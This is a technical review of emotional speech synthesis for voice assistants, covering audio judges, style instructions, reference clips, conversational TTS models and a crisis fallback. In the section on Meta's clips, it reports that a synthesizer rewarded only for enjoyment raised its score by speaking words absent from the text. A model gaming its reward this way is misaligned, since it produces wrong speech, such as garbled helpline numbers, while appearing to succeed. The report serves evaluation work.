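In *EmoS*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an audio judge to grade emotional intelligence in spoken dialogue. They had a language model write user turns in Chinese and English, with four replies to each, graded from 1 to 4. They then used a synthesizer to turn this text into more than 70,000 spoken pairs of a user turn and a reply. The judge, also called EmoS, learned to explain its reasoning before giving a grade. The training reward fell steeply with the size of the error, from 2 for the exact grade to 0.27 for a grade one step away.

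The table shows the share of replies that each judge graded exactly right. The real conversations are 531 examples from YouTube. The team kept an example only if at least three of four experts agreed on its grade.

| Judge | Synthetic dialogues | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| People (six graduate students) | 86.0% | – |
| EmoS | 83.8% | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 52.6% | 36.0% |
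| Random guessing | 26.4% | – |

Specialised training clearly helps, but the 21-point drop on real speech suggests that EmoS partly overfitted to its synthetic training data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that similar training and test material may have inflated the higher score. The test on real conversations also doesn't show how well EmoS would do on an unfamiliar synthesizer.

The rubrics are also lenient about tone. In the task on recognising emotion from the voice, a reply earns a 4 if words and tone both fit, and a 3 if the words fit but the tone is mechanical or mismatched. A 3 is meant to be good enough for general conversation. In one example, a sobbing user describes opening feedback from a job interview, and a reply that mentions the sadness, but in a neutral voice, gets a 3. A reply that said "I'm so sorry" in a gleeful voice could get the same grade. The rubric for delivering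 bad news is stricter and gives a 2 for an inappropriate tone.

The four replies differ in wording as well as delivery, so a judge can often grade them correctly from the words alone. Wang and colleagues report that general-purpose models tend to do this and overrate replies that make sense but have the wrong tone. A builder who borrows the rubrics should split them into separate grades for words and delivery, and give delivery its own passing mark.

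### A release check

Each of these tools misses different problems, and most need few resources to run. The check below runs on a fixed set of paired dialogues, with extra pairs for bereavement and crisis. The order of its steps matters because the early ones need almost no resources and can stop a bad release before anyone has to listen to it.

| Step | What to run | When to stop the release |
|---|---|---|
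| Requests | Compare what the synthesizer receives in the two halves of each pair | The requests are identical, or a style instruction is not on the approved list for that situation |
| Measurements | Pace, pitch, loudness and pauses, over several renderings of each reply | The average change within pairs misses the target, or has moved well away from the last release that listeners approved |
| Audio judge | One question about emotional fit, with the conversation and the words supplied | The judge fails to flag clips that the builder has deliberately spoiled |
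| Human listening | Every clip flagged by the measurements or the judge, and a random sample of the rest | Severe failures exceed the limit set in advance |

Each run should test the audio judge itself, because its provider may update the model behind it. The test should include some known failures, such as condolences spoken with a "euphoric" instruction, and some good human readings. If the judge misses the failures or flags the good readings, its other results for that run can't be trusted, and people have to listen to a larger sample.

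The random sample in the last step is essential because a lenient judge would leave most of the bad clips unflagged. The rule of three gives the sample size needed for a chosen failure limit. A team can use a smaller sample when a release changes nothing that affects the voice, but a new synthesizer, voice or set of style instructions needs the full listening test.

The listeners' verdicts are worth keeping because, after a few releases, the team will have hundreds of labelled clips from its own synthesizer and kinds of conversation. It can then measure how often its audio judge is wrong instead of relying on a result from 46 clips. The supplier of an online synthesizer may change it without notice, so the measurements should run every night, even when the team has released nothing.

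## Having the language model direct the delivery

The language model in a cascaded pipeline has the whole conversation in its input, so it can choose a tone as well as the words. It writes a style instruction with each reply, and the synthesizer receives both. The instruction is also text, so the builder can log, check and change it before anyone hears the result. ElevenLabs, which sells assistants built this way, calls the design "advanced cascaded" in *Cascaded vs Fused Models* and gives "reassuringly" and "with urgency" as typical instructions.

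### One reply, two messages

The table shows what the synthesizer might receive for the grieving user and for the pizza customer. The format is invented, and few synthesizers accept every field.

| Field | The user's sister has died | The user is choosing a topping |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "I'm here. Take all the time you need." | "I'm here. Take all the time you need." |
| Voice | The assistant's usual voice | The assistant's usual voice |
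| Instruction | "Speak softly but clearly, in a calm, steady tone. Leave a long pause after 'here'." | "Speak in a relaxed, friendly tone." |
| Speed | 0.85 | 1.0 |
| Laughs and sighs | Off | On |

The instruction for the grieving user describes a manner of speaking and leaves out the word "sad" because that word could produce a mournful voice. The speed is given only as a number, since the synthesizer might slow down twice if the instruction also asked for slow speech.

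The language model has to write the instruction before the reply, or a streaming assistant may speak "I'm here." in its default tone before the instruction is ready. At the Salesforce build's 34 milliseconds per token, however, a 20-token instruction delays the first word by about 0.7 seconds, nearly doubling the 755 milliseconds Qiu and colleagues measured. A builder can avoid most of this delay by having the model write a short label such as "gentle", which takes one or two tokens, and looking up the full instruction in a table. A fixed set of labels is also easier to test, and a program can reject any label outside it.

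### Choosing the instruction

*Interactive TTS* (Tian, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models choose a speaking style. The test used 30 video dialogues, with 50 turns in total where the assistant needed to change its style. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each model's instruction with a reference answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the reference on 34 of the 50 turns, the team's own small model on 26, and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 21.

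Some of the clues in those dialogues were in the picture or the user's voice. The choice seems easier when the text makes the situation clear. In *When the Persona Contradicts the Line*, Park and Li (2026) gave Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite a line and a written description of who was speaking and why. The model's delivery instructions pointed in the right direction, such as calmer or livelier, for 98% of English lines and 84% of Japanese ones. This test is more lenient than matching a full reference instruction, but a user who says that her sister has died describes the situation just as plainly.

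A builder might save time by choosing the style before the reply exists, or by having the model skip its written reasoning. Tian and colleagues' model matched 26 of 50 turns with both the reply and the reasoning, 23 without the reply, and 24 without the reasoning. Neither shortcut seems to reduce the matches much, and with only 50 turns, these differences could be chance.

An accurate description of a voice can still be a poor instruction for a synthesizer. In *Beyond Speech Captions*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had audio models describe how actors spoke lines from films, then gave the descriptions to the synthesizer CosyVoice 3 as instructions. One audio model's descriptions matched the actors' speech best on three automatic measures, yet they produced the speech least like the actors'. When an ordinary language model wrote the instructions from the dialogue, the resulting speech was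 slightly less similar to the recordings, on most measures, than speech generated with no instruction.

A line can be delivered well in more than one way, so Zhu and colleagues also had an automated audio judge, rather than human listeners, hear the three preceding lines and compare the synthetic clip with the actor's. The judge preferred the synthetic clip 16% of the time with the ordinary instructions and 12% of the time with none. The team then trained the language model by rewarding instructions that led the synthesizer to assign the actor's speech a higher probability. This raised the figure to 18%, but the judge still preferred the actor about four times out of five.

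Builders who cannot train a model can still choose instructions by the speech they produce. Zhu and colleagues generated eight instructions for each line. Picking the one that best described the actor's speech was barely better than picking at random, but picking by the sound of the output helped on every measure. For a fixed set of labels, a builder can write several instructions per label, listen to the output of each, and keep the one that sounds best.

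### Ways of sending it

The language model's choice can reach the synthesizer through several channels, which a builder can combine.

| Channel | Precision | Added delay | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and punctuation | Low, and it changes the reply itself | None, if the language model writes the reply that way | Works with any synthesizer, but only as a hint |
| Emotion tags | A named manner, sometimes for only a few words | A few tokens | Varies between products |
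| Free-text instructions | High on paper, but synthesizers often miss differences of degree | Up to a second, unless a label stands in for the text | Good with neutral words, poor when the words suggest another emotion |
| Numeric controls | Exact for speed or pitch, with no setting for kindness | Almost none | Good for speed |
| Reference clips | High for the overall manner | Almost none, if people choose the clips in advance | Strong, but a clip can change the voice as well |

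Wording is the only way to direct delivery that works with every synthesizer's input. Even a context-blind synthesizer can pick up some of the tone from "I'm so sorry about your sister. Take all the time you need", but the assistant can't mention the sister in every reply. The language model should write for speech in any case. In *Ready to Speak*, Thonet, Rozen and Besacier (2026) used as few as ten examples to train small models to avoid symbols, abbreviations and web addresses. They point out that a separate program for rewriting replies adds delay and can't start until it has complete sentences. Their tests measured how suitable the text was for speech, but not its tone.

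Synthesizers often miss fine distinctions in tags and free-text instructions. Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Hear What I Mean?*, had American listeners rate five synthesizers that accept written instructions. Only OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini-tts reliably expressed more emotion as the instruction went from "slightly" to "very" to "extremely". It was also the best at stressing a requested word, but listeners identified that word only 26.5% of the time, compared with about 14% by guessing. The other four were research models, and newer systems may do better, but "slightly softer" and "much softer" may still sound the same.

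Results are better for broad styles. Tian and colleagues tested 21 styles on 6,300 samples, half with neutral words and half with words that suited the style. As scored by an audio judge, three existing synthesizers followed the instruction in 80% to 81% of cases, and a version the team had trained for the purpose did so in 90%. Yang and colleagues report 85.7% for their own synthesizer, also scored by an audio judge. These scores may be too high, because audio judges tend to infer emotion from the words.

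Instructions are less effective when the text to be spoken suggests a different emotion. In *CoCoEmo* (2026), speech from CosyVoice 2 matched the requested emotion less closely as the conflict with the text grew. Adjusting the network's internal activity worked better, but a builder cannot do that through a commercial synthesizer's interface. The reference clip can also interfere with instructions. *FlexiVoice* followed emotional instructions well with a neutral clip, but a sad clip could still affect a happy instruction until the team trained it on such conflicts. A builder who relies on written instructions should therefore start from a neutral clip.

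Park and Li traced where the instruction gets lost in such conflicts. They gave each line two contexts. For example, "You missed the tram by about ten seconds" is said by a helpful stranger on a rainy platform in one version and by a weary parent to a teenager who has come home late in the other. Gemini wrote a phrase describing each delivery, a smaller model converted the phrase into strengths for eight emotions, and the synthesizer IndexTTS-2.5 spoke the line. Software then checked whether the two recordings differed in the intended direction on valence or arousal, which would happen half the time by chance.

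| Stage | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's phrase | 98% | 84% |
| Strengths of eight emotions | 83% | 46% |
| Speech | 66% | 55% |
| Speech, with a numeric duration control added | 74% | 65% |

Each stage was scored differently, so the drops between stages are only approximate. But in Japanese the conversion to eight emotions was clearly a weak point. The duration control, a single number for how long the line should last, helped in both languages. In English, removing the emotion information but keeping the duration control left the score at 74%, so the emotion information added nothing measurable. The English scores may also be too high, because removing both controls still gave 69%, when the synthesizer should have had no way to distinguish the two situations.

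Retraining the smaller model raised the scores to 84% in English and 75% in Japanese. The improvement was smaller when ten listeners per language matched recordings to situations, with the share of correct English judgments rising from 62% to 69%.

Numeric controls are crude when a language model sets them by itself. In *Spoken DialogSum* (2025), GPT-4o mini chose one of eight emotions for each line of a dialogue and set speed and pitch variation to low, medium or high. A builder who has measured the voice can be more exact. For example, slowing speech by 15% means multiplying its duration by 1/0.85, or about 1.18, which is within the range of 0.7 to 1.4 that Park and Li used.

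### Meta's matched clips

A reference clip can convey a manner of speaking that is hard to put into words. *Enhancing Conversational TTS with Cascaded Prompting and ICL-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Ouyang, Leem et al., 2026) describes a system built at Meta in which the language model chooses the clip. Llama 3 70B receives the conversation and writes a style token, a label for a speaking style. The synthesizer then imitates the clip that matches the label. Adding a style takes one good recording and no retraining.

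People matched voice actors' recordings to the labels by ear, considering prosody, valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control a speaker sounds). The team then generated at least ten samples from each candidate clip and scored them with an automatic measure of how enjoyable speech is to hear. They chose the clip with the highest estimated lower bound on its scores, which favours a consistent clip over one that is sometimes excellent and sometimes bad. Finally, listeners rejected clips that led to invented words or unnatural breathing.

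The synthesizer has two stages, each with its own clip. The first predicts speech tokens in sequence and mainly controls prosody. The second turns the tokens into sound and mainly controls timbre, the quality that makes a voice recognisable. An actor's recordings vary in volume, room sound and timbre from session to session, so changing the second stage's clip with every style made the assistant sound like different speakers. Ouyang and colleagues kept a separate prosody clip for each style but shared timbre clips across broader categories of styles. The prosody clip can come from a different person, because the second stage restores the assistant's voice.

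The team also improved the prosody stage with reinforcement learning. The reward for each attempt was:

R = 1.0 × enjoyment score − 3.0 × CTC loss

CTC (connectionist temporal classification) loss measures how badly the speech tokens fit the words of the text. When the team rewarded enjoyment alone, the model raised its score while speaking words that were not in the text, which would be dangerous in a reply containing a helpline number. A further penalty kept the model close to its original version. Listeners preferred the trained model to the original by a net 7.1% (95% interval 4.0% to 10.2%), which is the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost.

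To test the clips, Ouyang and colleagues compared the system with a baseline that lacked them. Fifty crowd raters judged naturalness on 400 samples for each of ten voices, and the clips gave a net win of 7.5%. Five expert raters judged expressivity on 50 samples from an emotional-wellness dataset, based on how well the delivery suited the conversation. The system's net win was 79.6% over the baseline and 5.6% over GPT-4o.

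If each of the 250 expert ratings counts as one comparison, the system had 199 more wins than losses against the baseline and 14 more against GPT-4o. The first lead is far too large to be chance, but the second could easily be. It is about 6 percentage points, and the margin of error is about 12 points even if all the ratings are independent.

But it does not show how much of the gain came from choosing the right style. The baseline had no clip in its prosody stage, so the system benefited from both a carefully selected recording and a match between that recording and the conversation. All 50 samples were about emotional wellness, and one gentle clip might have suited nearly all of them. Separating the two effects would require a version that used a single good clip throughout or assigned the clips to conversations at random. This comparison is worth running before adding style tokens, because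 an assistant that handles only such conversations doesn't need them if one clip does as well.

### What commercial products offer

Delay used to be a reason to avoid expressive synthesizers. ElevenLabs released its first model with tags such as [whispers] in 2025, but *Introducing Eleven v3 (alpha)* recommended the company's older models for live conversation. ElevenLabs later released a faster version for assistants and used it to launch a feature for reassuring and calming users, according to *Introducing Expressive Mode for ElevenAgents*. The feature now runs on Eleven v4 Turbo, a newer model. *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model* (Staniszewski and Dabkowski, 2026) gives its median time to first speech as about 150 milliseconds.

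According to ElevenLabs' *Expressive mode* documentation, developers control the tone by writing rules into the language model's standing instructions, for example to use a calm and empathetic tone when a user is frustrated. The language model can also insert tags, but each affects only about the next four or five words. In the running example, a [slow] tag at the start would wear off around "Take all the", and "time you need" would return to normal speed. For sensitive conversations, the documentation also recommends a patient turn-taking setting, which gives users more time before the assistant speaks.

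Google introduced audio tags with Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS. According to GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini*, general directions set the pace, tone and accent, and inline tags can change the delivery mid-sentence. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS lets developers keep acting notes separate from the dialogue. On Google DeepMind's *Speech generation* page, the new model scores 4.34 for following a single style tag, compared with 3.97 for the conversational version of Eleven v3 and 3.37 for Cartesia's Sonic 3.6. The comparison leaves out Eleven v4, which Staniszewski and Dabkowski describe as following tags more accurately than earlier models. None of these scores is specific to sad or crisis conversations.

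Each synthesizer has its own tags, which makes it harder to switch between them. LiveKit's *Making voice agents sound human with expressive mode* describes a software layer that adds instructions to the language model's prompt so that the model marks up its reply in a common format. The layer then converts the marks for synthesizers from Fish Audio, Inworld, Cartesia or xAI. Developers can also restrict the delivery, for instance by setting a slow pace and turning off laughter.

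### Why a personality setting is not enough

Some companies let users choose the assistant's manner. Amazon offers four personality styles for Alexa+ (Brief, Chill, Sweet and Sassy), which change both its wording and its tone. *Gemini could finally let you choose how friendly it sounds* (Pal, 2026) reports that Google is testing settings for Gemini's energy, warmth, formality and speed.

Like a fixed style instruction, such a setting stays the same in every conversation. Amazon describes Sweet as the user's "biggest cheerleader", which would be the wrong manner for someone whose sister has just died. Users can change the style whenever they like, but only on one device at a time, and a grieving user is unlikely to think of it.

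A user's preference, such as a dislike of soft voices, is still useful as one input to the language model's choice. But the model has to be able to override a setting that doesn't suit the conversation, especially one like Sassy, which includes playful sarcasm.

### Faults and their signs

An ignored instruction is easy to overlook because the speech is fluent and the log looks correct. A builder can find the fault by synthesizing one neutral sentence several times as "calm" and several times as "excited". If listeners cannot sort the clips, the instruction has no effect. LiveKit's expressive mode, for example, does nothing when the synthesizer lacks a supported tag format, and speech continues as normal. An instruction can also fail because the language model wrote a label that was not on the list it was given.

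Overacting, which Michel and colleagues noticed in IndexTTS2, is more obvious. In a sad conversation, it can include sobs, heavy sighs and a trembling voice. The builder should first remove emotion words and non-verbal sounds from the instruction. Adding "slightly" may not help, since four of the five synthesizers in Lin and colleagues' test did not respond to it reliably.

Sometimes a synthesizer reads a delivery instruction aloud, so the user hears the word "sighs" in the middle of a condolence. Chaudhury, Godbole and colleagues (2024) met this problem in *Humane Speech Synthesis through Zero-Shot Emotion and Disfluency Generation*, when GPT-4 played a patient for nursing students and wrote cues such as "cries softly" into its lines. Most synthesizers need clean text, so their program removed the cues, synthesized the remaining words and inserted recorded sounds.

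Streaming can cause the same fault. If the two-sentence instruction for the grieving user is sent in brackets before the reply, a rule that splits text at every full stop will cut it in half, and the second half may look like ordinary text. LiveKit repairs common tag errors before synthesis, but it also strips tags from the transcript that users see, so the transcript won't show whether one was read aloud. A better check is to run a speech recognizer on the audio and look for words that are not in the reply.

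Voice drift makes the assistant sound like a different person from one turn to the next. Tian and colleagues reduced it by placing the same reference recording at the start of the synthesizer's input on every turn. Ouyang and colleagues flagged a clip as drifting when its similarity to the target voice fell below 0.7, on a measure where 1 means identical. Such measures also respond to changes in style, so a person should listen to the flagged clips. LiveKit found that emotion and pitch drifted within a reply when the synthesizer received one sentence at a time, and its software now sends larger chunks.

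If the first sentence of a reply is in the default tone and the rest is not, the instruction probably arrived late. The program should hold the text until it has a label. If the label takes too long, the program can reuse the one from the previous turn, which is usually a reasonable guess if the conversation was already sad.

When the language model misreads the user's mood, the error appears in the log as an unsuitable delivery instruction, which the synthesizer follows. If a user says "I'm fine" in a breaking voice, for example, the model might label its reply cheerful. An emotion recognizer's note on how the user sounded may help, but it can also be wrong.

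### A fallback for crisis content

Using a bright voice after a death can hurt the user, which is worse than sounding slightly odd by using a soft voice when talking about pizza. If the bright voice does 20 times as much harm, the soft voice is the better choice whenever the chance that the user is bereaved exceeds 1/(1 + 20), or about 5%. The figure of 20 is invented, but any large ratio supports using the soft voice well before the assistant is sure.

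The fallback is one preset in the assistant's usual voice, with the calm, unhurried delivery that suits bereavement and panic. It uses a clip or instruction that listeners have already approved, a speed of about 0.85, and no tags, laughs or sighs. The assistant also waits longer before taking its turn. It switches to this preset when any of these conditions holds:

- A classifier finds a mention of death, suicide, self-harm, abuse or immediate danger in the user's words.
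- The language model chooses the label for a crisis.
- The instruction is missing, unreadable or not on the approved list, and there is no earlier label to reuse.

The classifier can run on the user's transcript while the language model writes the reply, so it need not add delay. It should be sensitive enough to catch indirect phrases such as "she didn't make it", even if that causes false alarms.

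Once the fallback is on, it stays on until the conversation ends or the user asks for a different voice. A grieving user may next say only "yeah" or "I don't know", and a classifier that judged each turn separately would switch the assistant back to its everyday tone. The fallback also overrides the personality setting and any other label the language model chooses.

Some safety messages never change, such as the sentence that gives a helpline number. The builder can synthesize these once, have listeners approve the recordings and play the stored files, so that they sound the same every time. To test the rule, the builder can run a conversation about a death while forcing the language model to choose the label "excited". The request sent to the synthesizer should contain the fallback preset, both for that reply and for the next one, with the user saying only "yeah" in between.

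## Giving the synthesizer the conversation

A style instruction reduces a whole conversation to a few words, such as "calm, steady tone". Conversational speech synthesis instead gives the synthesizer earlier turns of the dialogue, as text or audio. The language model still writes the reply, so the builder can check the words before anyone hears them. The synthesizer learns from recorded dialogues instead of separate sentences, so it can learn p(prosody | text, context) and not only a blend over all contexts. How well it does so depends on the recordings and on how much the synthesizer uses the history.

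### From text encoders to graphs

*Listen Before You Speak* (2026) traces recent work back to DailyTalk, a set of 2,541 recorded conversations between a man and a woman, totaling about 20 hours. According to Tian and colleagues, the synthesizer published with DailyTalk encoded the earlier turns with BERT, a network that turns text into lists of numbers. A text encoder like this can capture that someone has lost a wallet, but not how upset they sounded.

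Later systems added the sound of earlier turns. In *Multimodal Fine-grained Context Interaction Graph Modeling for Conversational Speech Synthesis*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that "I lost my wallet" calls for a concerned reply and "I lost my pen" for a relaxed one, and that the user will probably say the two words differently. Their system, MFCIG-CSS, builds two graphs, or networks of linked points, one to track how meaning develops from turn to turn and the other to track prosody. Both graphs include each earlier word as text and as sound, with links to the turn that follows. The system averages the results and adds them to the input of a conventional synthesizer.

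Twenty graduate students rated the prosody of MFCIG-CSS at 3.90 out of 5, compared with 3.80 for the best earlier system and 3.51 for MFCIG-CSS without its graphs. The drop without the graphs is evidence that history helps, because the rest of the system stayed the same. But DailyTalk contains everyday chat, so these ratings don't show how well the system handles grief. The two replies in the wallet and pen example also have different words, so a synthesizer might get both right from the reply alone.

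### Sesame's Conversational Speech Model

Newer models need no hand-designed graph. They process the dialogue as one sequence of text and audio tokens, much as a language model processes a page of text. Iribe and Kumar describe how Sesame's Conversational Speech Model does this. After the user says that her sister has died, the steps are:

1. The system transcribes her turn, and a codec called Mimi converts the recording into 12.5 frames per second. Each frame has one semantic token and several acoustic ones.
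2. Her turn joins the sequence as text, with a label for the speaker, and as audio tokens. Earlier turns, including the assistant's own, are already there in the same form.
3. The text of the reply goes at the end.
4. A large network, the backbone, uses the whole sequence to predict the semantic token of the reply's first frame.
5. A much smaller network, the decoder, predicts that frame's acoustic tokens.
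6. The finished frame joins the sequence, and steps 4 and 5 repeat until the reply is complete.
7. The reply stays in the sequence as context for the next turn.

Sesame's model works much like Voxtral, but it starts from the conversation instead of a reference clip. It therefore receives different inputs for the grieving user and the pizza customer, even though the reply is the same 37 characters.

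Sesame trained its model in three sizes. The smallest has a backbone of 1 billion parameters and a decoder of 100 million, and the largest has a backbone of 8 billion and a decoder of 300 million. The decoder has to run for every frame, so keeping it small reduces the delay. To save memory, Sesame trained the decoder on only a random sixteenth of the frames, which had no visible effect on its error.

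The sequence holds up to 2,048 tokens, or about two minutes of conversation. To test whether the model used earlier audio, the team checked if it kept to one pronunciation of words such as "route" over several turns. Larger models generally did better. Earlier audio can therefore affect the output, but keeping a pronunciation consistent is much simpler than choosing a fitting tone, and in Sesame's listening study people still preferred the human recordings once they had heard the context. The model also doesn't handle turn-taking, so the assistant still needs a turn detector that waits through the user's pauses.

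### FireRedTTS-2 in a working assistant

Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, built a synthesizer that uses the same alternating text and audio. *FireRedTTS-2* (Xie, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues that emotion labels are a worse solution because the language model needs extra training to write them. That training is not always necessary, since several commercial products now get labels from a language model through prompting alone.

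Xie and colleagues trained the synthesizer on 1.1 million hours of single-speaker speech and 300,000 hours of dialogue. For the chat version, they added 15 hours of speech from one woman expressing surprise, sadness, happiness, concern, apology and anger. These recordings had no surrounding conversation, so a language model wrote the context and a synthesizer spoke it.

Xie and colleagues tested the chat version on 30 exchanges for each emotion and labelled the replies by ear. The replies had the intended emotion in 87% of cases for both sadness and concern, 93% for apology and 77% for anger. With 30 cases, a result of 87% is compatible with a true rate from about 70% to 95%. A language model also wrote each reply to suit its emotion, so the words may have been enough to suggest the tone. They did not test the synthesizer without the earlier turn, which would have shown whether the words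 were enough.

*FireRedChat* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that gives the synthesizer the user's recording. A language model that accepts audio writes a text reply to the recording, and FireRedTTS-2 then receives both the reply and the recording. The system passes on the original recording rather than a noise-reduced copy, to preserve cues other than the words. The team measured interruptions, turn endings and delay, but not tone, and they list an older synthesizer in the setup for those tests.

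### COT-TTS: a written plan before the speech

COT-TTS adds a written plan between the conversation and the speech. COT stands for "chain of thought", the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. In the version by Bian, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *COT-TTS*, the model receives a recording of the dialogue so far, the text to speak and a reference clip that sets the voice. It first writes a transcript of the dialogue with emotion labels. Then it reasons about the new line under five headings:

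- what the line does, such as giving an opinion or answering someone
- what is happening in the scene
- what the speaker is thinking and why they are saying this
- what effect the speaker hopes to have
- how the speaker's emotion has developed

The model adds a duration in seconds, a number for emotional intensity and a summary before generating the speech. In one example, one speaker is angry about a broken promise and the other has to say "I really tried to come early." The plan is an earnest, apologetic delivery to ease the anger, lasting 3.5 seconds at an intensity of 0.75.

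The same network generates both the plan and the speech, so it can still draw on the recording for anything the plan leaves out. However, it is limited by its codec, which uses 32 "global" tokens for overall qualities such as the speaker's voice and a stream of semantic tokens that mainly hold the words. The model keeps a single set of global tokens for the whole history, so it may lose some of the tone of individual turns.

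The training data came from about 100,000 hours of Chinese and English films, television, radio plays and short dramas. Xue, Feng and colleagues (2026), who propose a public competition on the same task in *ISCSLP 2026 CoT-TTS Challenge*, attribute the choice of drama to DailyTalk's few speakers and simple situations. Software divided the recordings into lines and scenes, an emotion recognizer labelled the lines, and a language model used the three to five preceding lines to write the reasoning for each line. This gave Bian and colleagues 9 million training samples, of which 1 million passed stricter checks.

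Automatic reasoning on this scale is bound to contain mistakes. In their competition entry, *Bridging Data, Reasoning, and Alignment*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model check whether the reasoning was consistent with the dialogue before they trained on it.

Bian and colleagues trained models of 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters in three stages. The first stage taught basic speech recognition and synthesis, the second used the 9 million samples, and the third used the stricter million and a million ordinary synthesis samples. Listeners rated the smaller model's English speech at 2.15 after the first stage, 3.15 after the second and 4.15 after the third.

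The test set has 800 lines, half English and half Chinese, from sources kept out of the training data. Bian and colleagues compared their models with seven cascades of 34 to 39 billion parameters. In six of them, a language model read the dialogue and wrote a style instruction for one of two synthesizers, Fish Audio 2 or VoxCPM2. In the seventh, an audio model spoke the line and a converter changed the voice. Software also compared each clip with the actor's original. The table lists English results before Chinese ones and gives ranges for the cascades.

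| System | Listeners' rating (1 to 5) | Duration error, seconds | Pitch correlation | Emotional consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven cascades | 3.05–3.50 / 3.15–3.95 | 5.1–12.5 / 4.9–5.7 | 0.12–0.23 / 0.12–0.22 | 0.91–0.95 / 0.92–0.96 |
| COT-TTS, 0.6 billion | 4.15 / 4.20 | 1.2 / 1.1 | 0.17 / 0.15 | 0.95 / 0.95 |
| COT-TTS, 1.7 billion | 4.05 / 4.15 | 1.1 / 0.9 | 0.21 / 0.20 | 0.95 / 0.96 |
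| 0.6 billion, plan edited | 3.50 / 3.35 | 0.8 / 0.9 | 0.09 / 0.11 | 0.93 / 0.94 |
| 1.7 billion, plan edited | 3.85 / 3.90 | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.18 / 0.14 | 0.95 / 0.96 |

### What the COT-TTS results mean

The listeners clearly liked COT-TTS, but their scores don't isolate its use of context. Each listener heard the dialogue and the line, read the plan, and gave a single score covering how well the delivery suited the dialogue, how well it matched the plan, and how good it sounded.

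Bian and colleagues don't report how many ratings they collected, but every average is a multiple of 0.05, as it would be with 20 ratings per system in each language. If those 20 ratings varied as much as the ones in the tests by Yang and colleagues, each average would have a margin of error of about 0.4. The lead over most of the cascades is probably real, but the gap between 4.20 and the best Chinese cascade's 3.95 could be due to chance.

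The automatic measures give little evidence that tone improved. Pitch correlation did not improve, and several cascades matched the actors' pitch movements more closely than the smaller COT-TTS model did. That alone doesn't show that the model failed, since a line can be spoken well with more than one intonation.

Emotional consistency scores hardly differed between the systems, and the metric is a poor guide because it ignores valence. Bian and colleagues define intensity as I = 0.7A + 0.3D, where A is arousal and D is dominance, and score how close the synthetic clip's intensity is to the actor's. A delighted clip and a furious one, each with an arousal of 0.8 and a dominance of 0.7, would both have an intensity of 0.77 and count as perfectly consistent with each other.

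The large drop in duration error seems to come more from cleaner training data than from the conversation. By the end of the second training stage, the smaller model had trained on 9 million lines in context, but its English duration error was still 5.8 seconds, about the same as most of the cascades. It fell to 1.2 seconds only after the final stage.

The test lines also resemble the training data. They come from different productions, but from the same kinds of drama, and were processed with the same software. The team then kept only lines where both a language model and people rated the automatically generated reasoning and its match with the audio highly. COT-TTS was trained for exactly this task, while the cascades combined general-purpose models. The results are good evidence that COT-TTS can continue a dramatic scene, but much weaker evidence that it would comfort a caller.

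The missing comparison is between COT-TTS given the right dialogue and the same model given none or the wrong one. Anyone evaluating a conversational synthesizer can make this comparison by swapping the histories in the paired dialogues described earlier. If listeners prefer neither version, the history isn't improving the tone.

For now, a written plan is more useful as a log of what went wrong than as a safety control. A builder could in principle edit the plan to correct the delivery before the user hears it, but listeners' ratings fell by 0.20 to 0.85 when a second language model lightly revised the plans. Large edits caused repeated words, trailing sounds or abnormally fast speech. Moderate changes to duration or intensity worked better, but Bian and colleagues found it hard to impose a happy emotion on an angry scene. A builder might therefore be unable to make the voice calm in a panicked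 conversation.

Getting the words right also matters when a reply contains a helpline number. In English, a speech recognizer found errors in about 4% of the smaller model's words and 5% of the larger model's, compared with about 1% for the most accurate cascade.

### Condensing the history

Much of a long conversation has no bearing on how the next line should sound. *AuEmoChat* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shortens the history by merging similar tokens within each turn, favouring information about emotion. It also replaces the usual seven emotion labels with 750 codes learned from emotional speech. Merging 30% of the tokens gave the best results. Without any merging, listeners' ratings for emotion fell from 3.98 to 3.75, so a longer input can make the tone worse.

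Thirty listeners gave the best earlier system, Chain-Talker, 3.76 for emotion. Jia and colleagues also removed the history from AuEmoChat's final stage, which turns speech tokens into sound. The emotion rating fell only to 3.87, but the word error rate rose from 9% to 14%. Even 9% is too high for an assistant that gives safety information. The stage that chooses the emotion still had the history, so this test doesn't show how AuEmoChat would sound without any history.

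Interactive TTS goes further and condenses the conversation into a written instruction. Its synthesizer receives only this instruction. The conversation itself affects the synthesizer only during training, when a judge with access to it chooses the more suitable of two clips. Tian and colleagues compared Interactive TTS with systems that pass on the conversation in other forms. All the systems spoke the same replies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the empathy of the speech from 1 to 5.

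| System | What the speech generator receives | Empathy, average | Empathy for sad users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive TTS | A written instruction | 3.55 | 3.83 |
| Qwen3-Omni's speech module | Internal signals from a model that has the history | 2.96 | 3.39 |
| Harness TTS | Contextual information prepared by a language model | 2.78 | 3.29 |
| GPT-Talker | Earlier turns as tokens | 2.15 | 2.57 |
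| An earlier CoT-TTS model | Earlier turns as tokens, with written reasoning | 2.05 | 2.33 |

The CoT-TTS model in this table comes from the competition run by Xue, Feng and colleagues, so its low score may not apply to the later models by Bian and colleagues. The score does show that training a model on drama and having it write out its reasoning don't guarantee an empathetic voice.

In the table, written instructions seem to work better than raw history, but the systems also differ in the quality of their synthesizers. On the full benchmark, which includes explicit requests about style, Interactive TTS scored 3.82. The synthesizer it started from scored 3.57 without the added training, already higher than any of the other four systems. Removing the training with the context-aware judge lowered the score only to 3.81, so most of the gain came from teaching the synthesizer to follow instructions.

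In tests by Yang and colleagues, whether the synthesizer generated each turn alone or kept the dialogue's history mattered less than giving it a style description for each line. For an assistant that already sends good style instructions, the history is therefore worth adding only if a listening test shows an improvement.

### Inworld's commercial version

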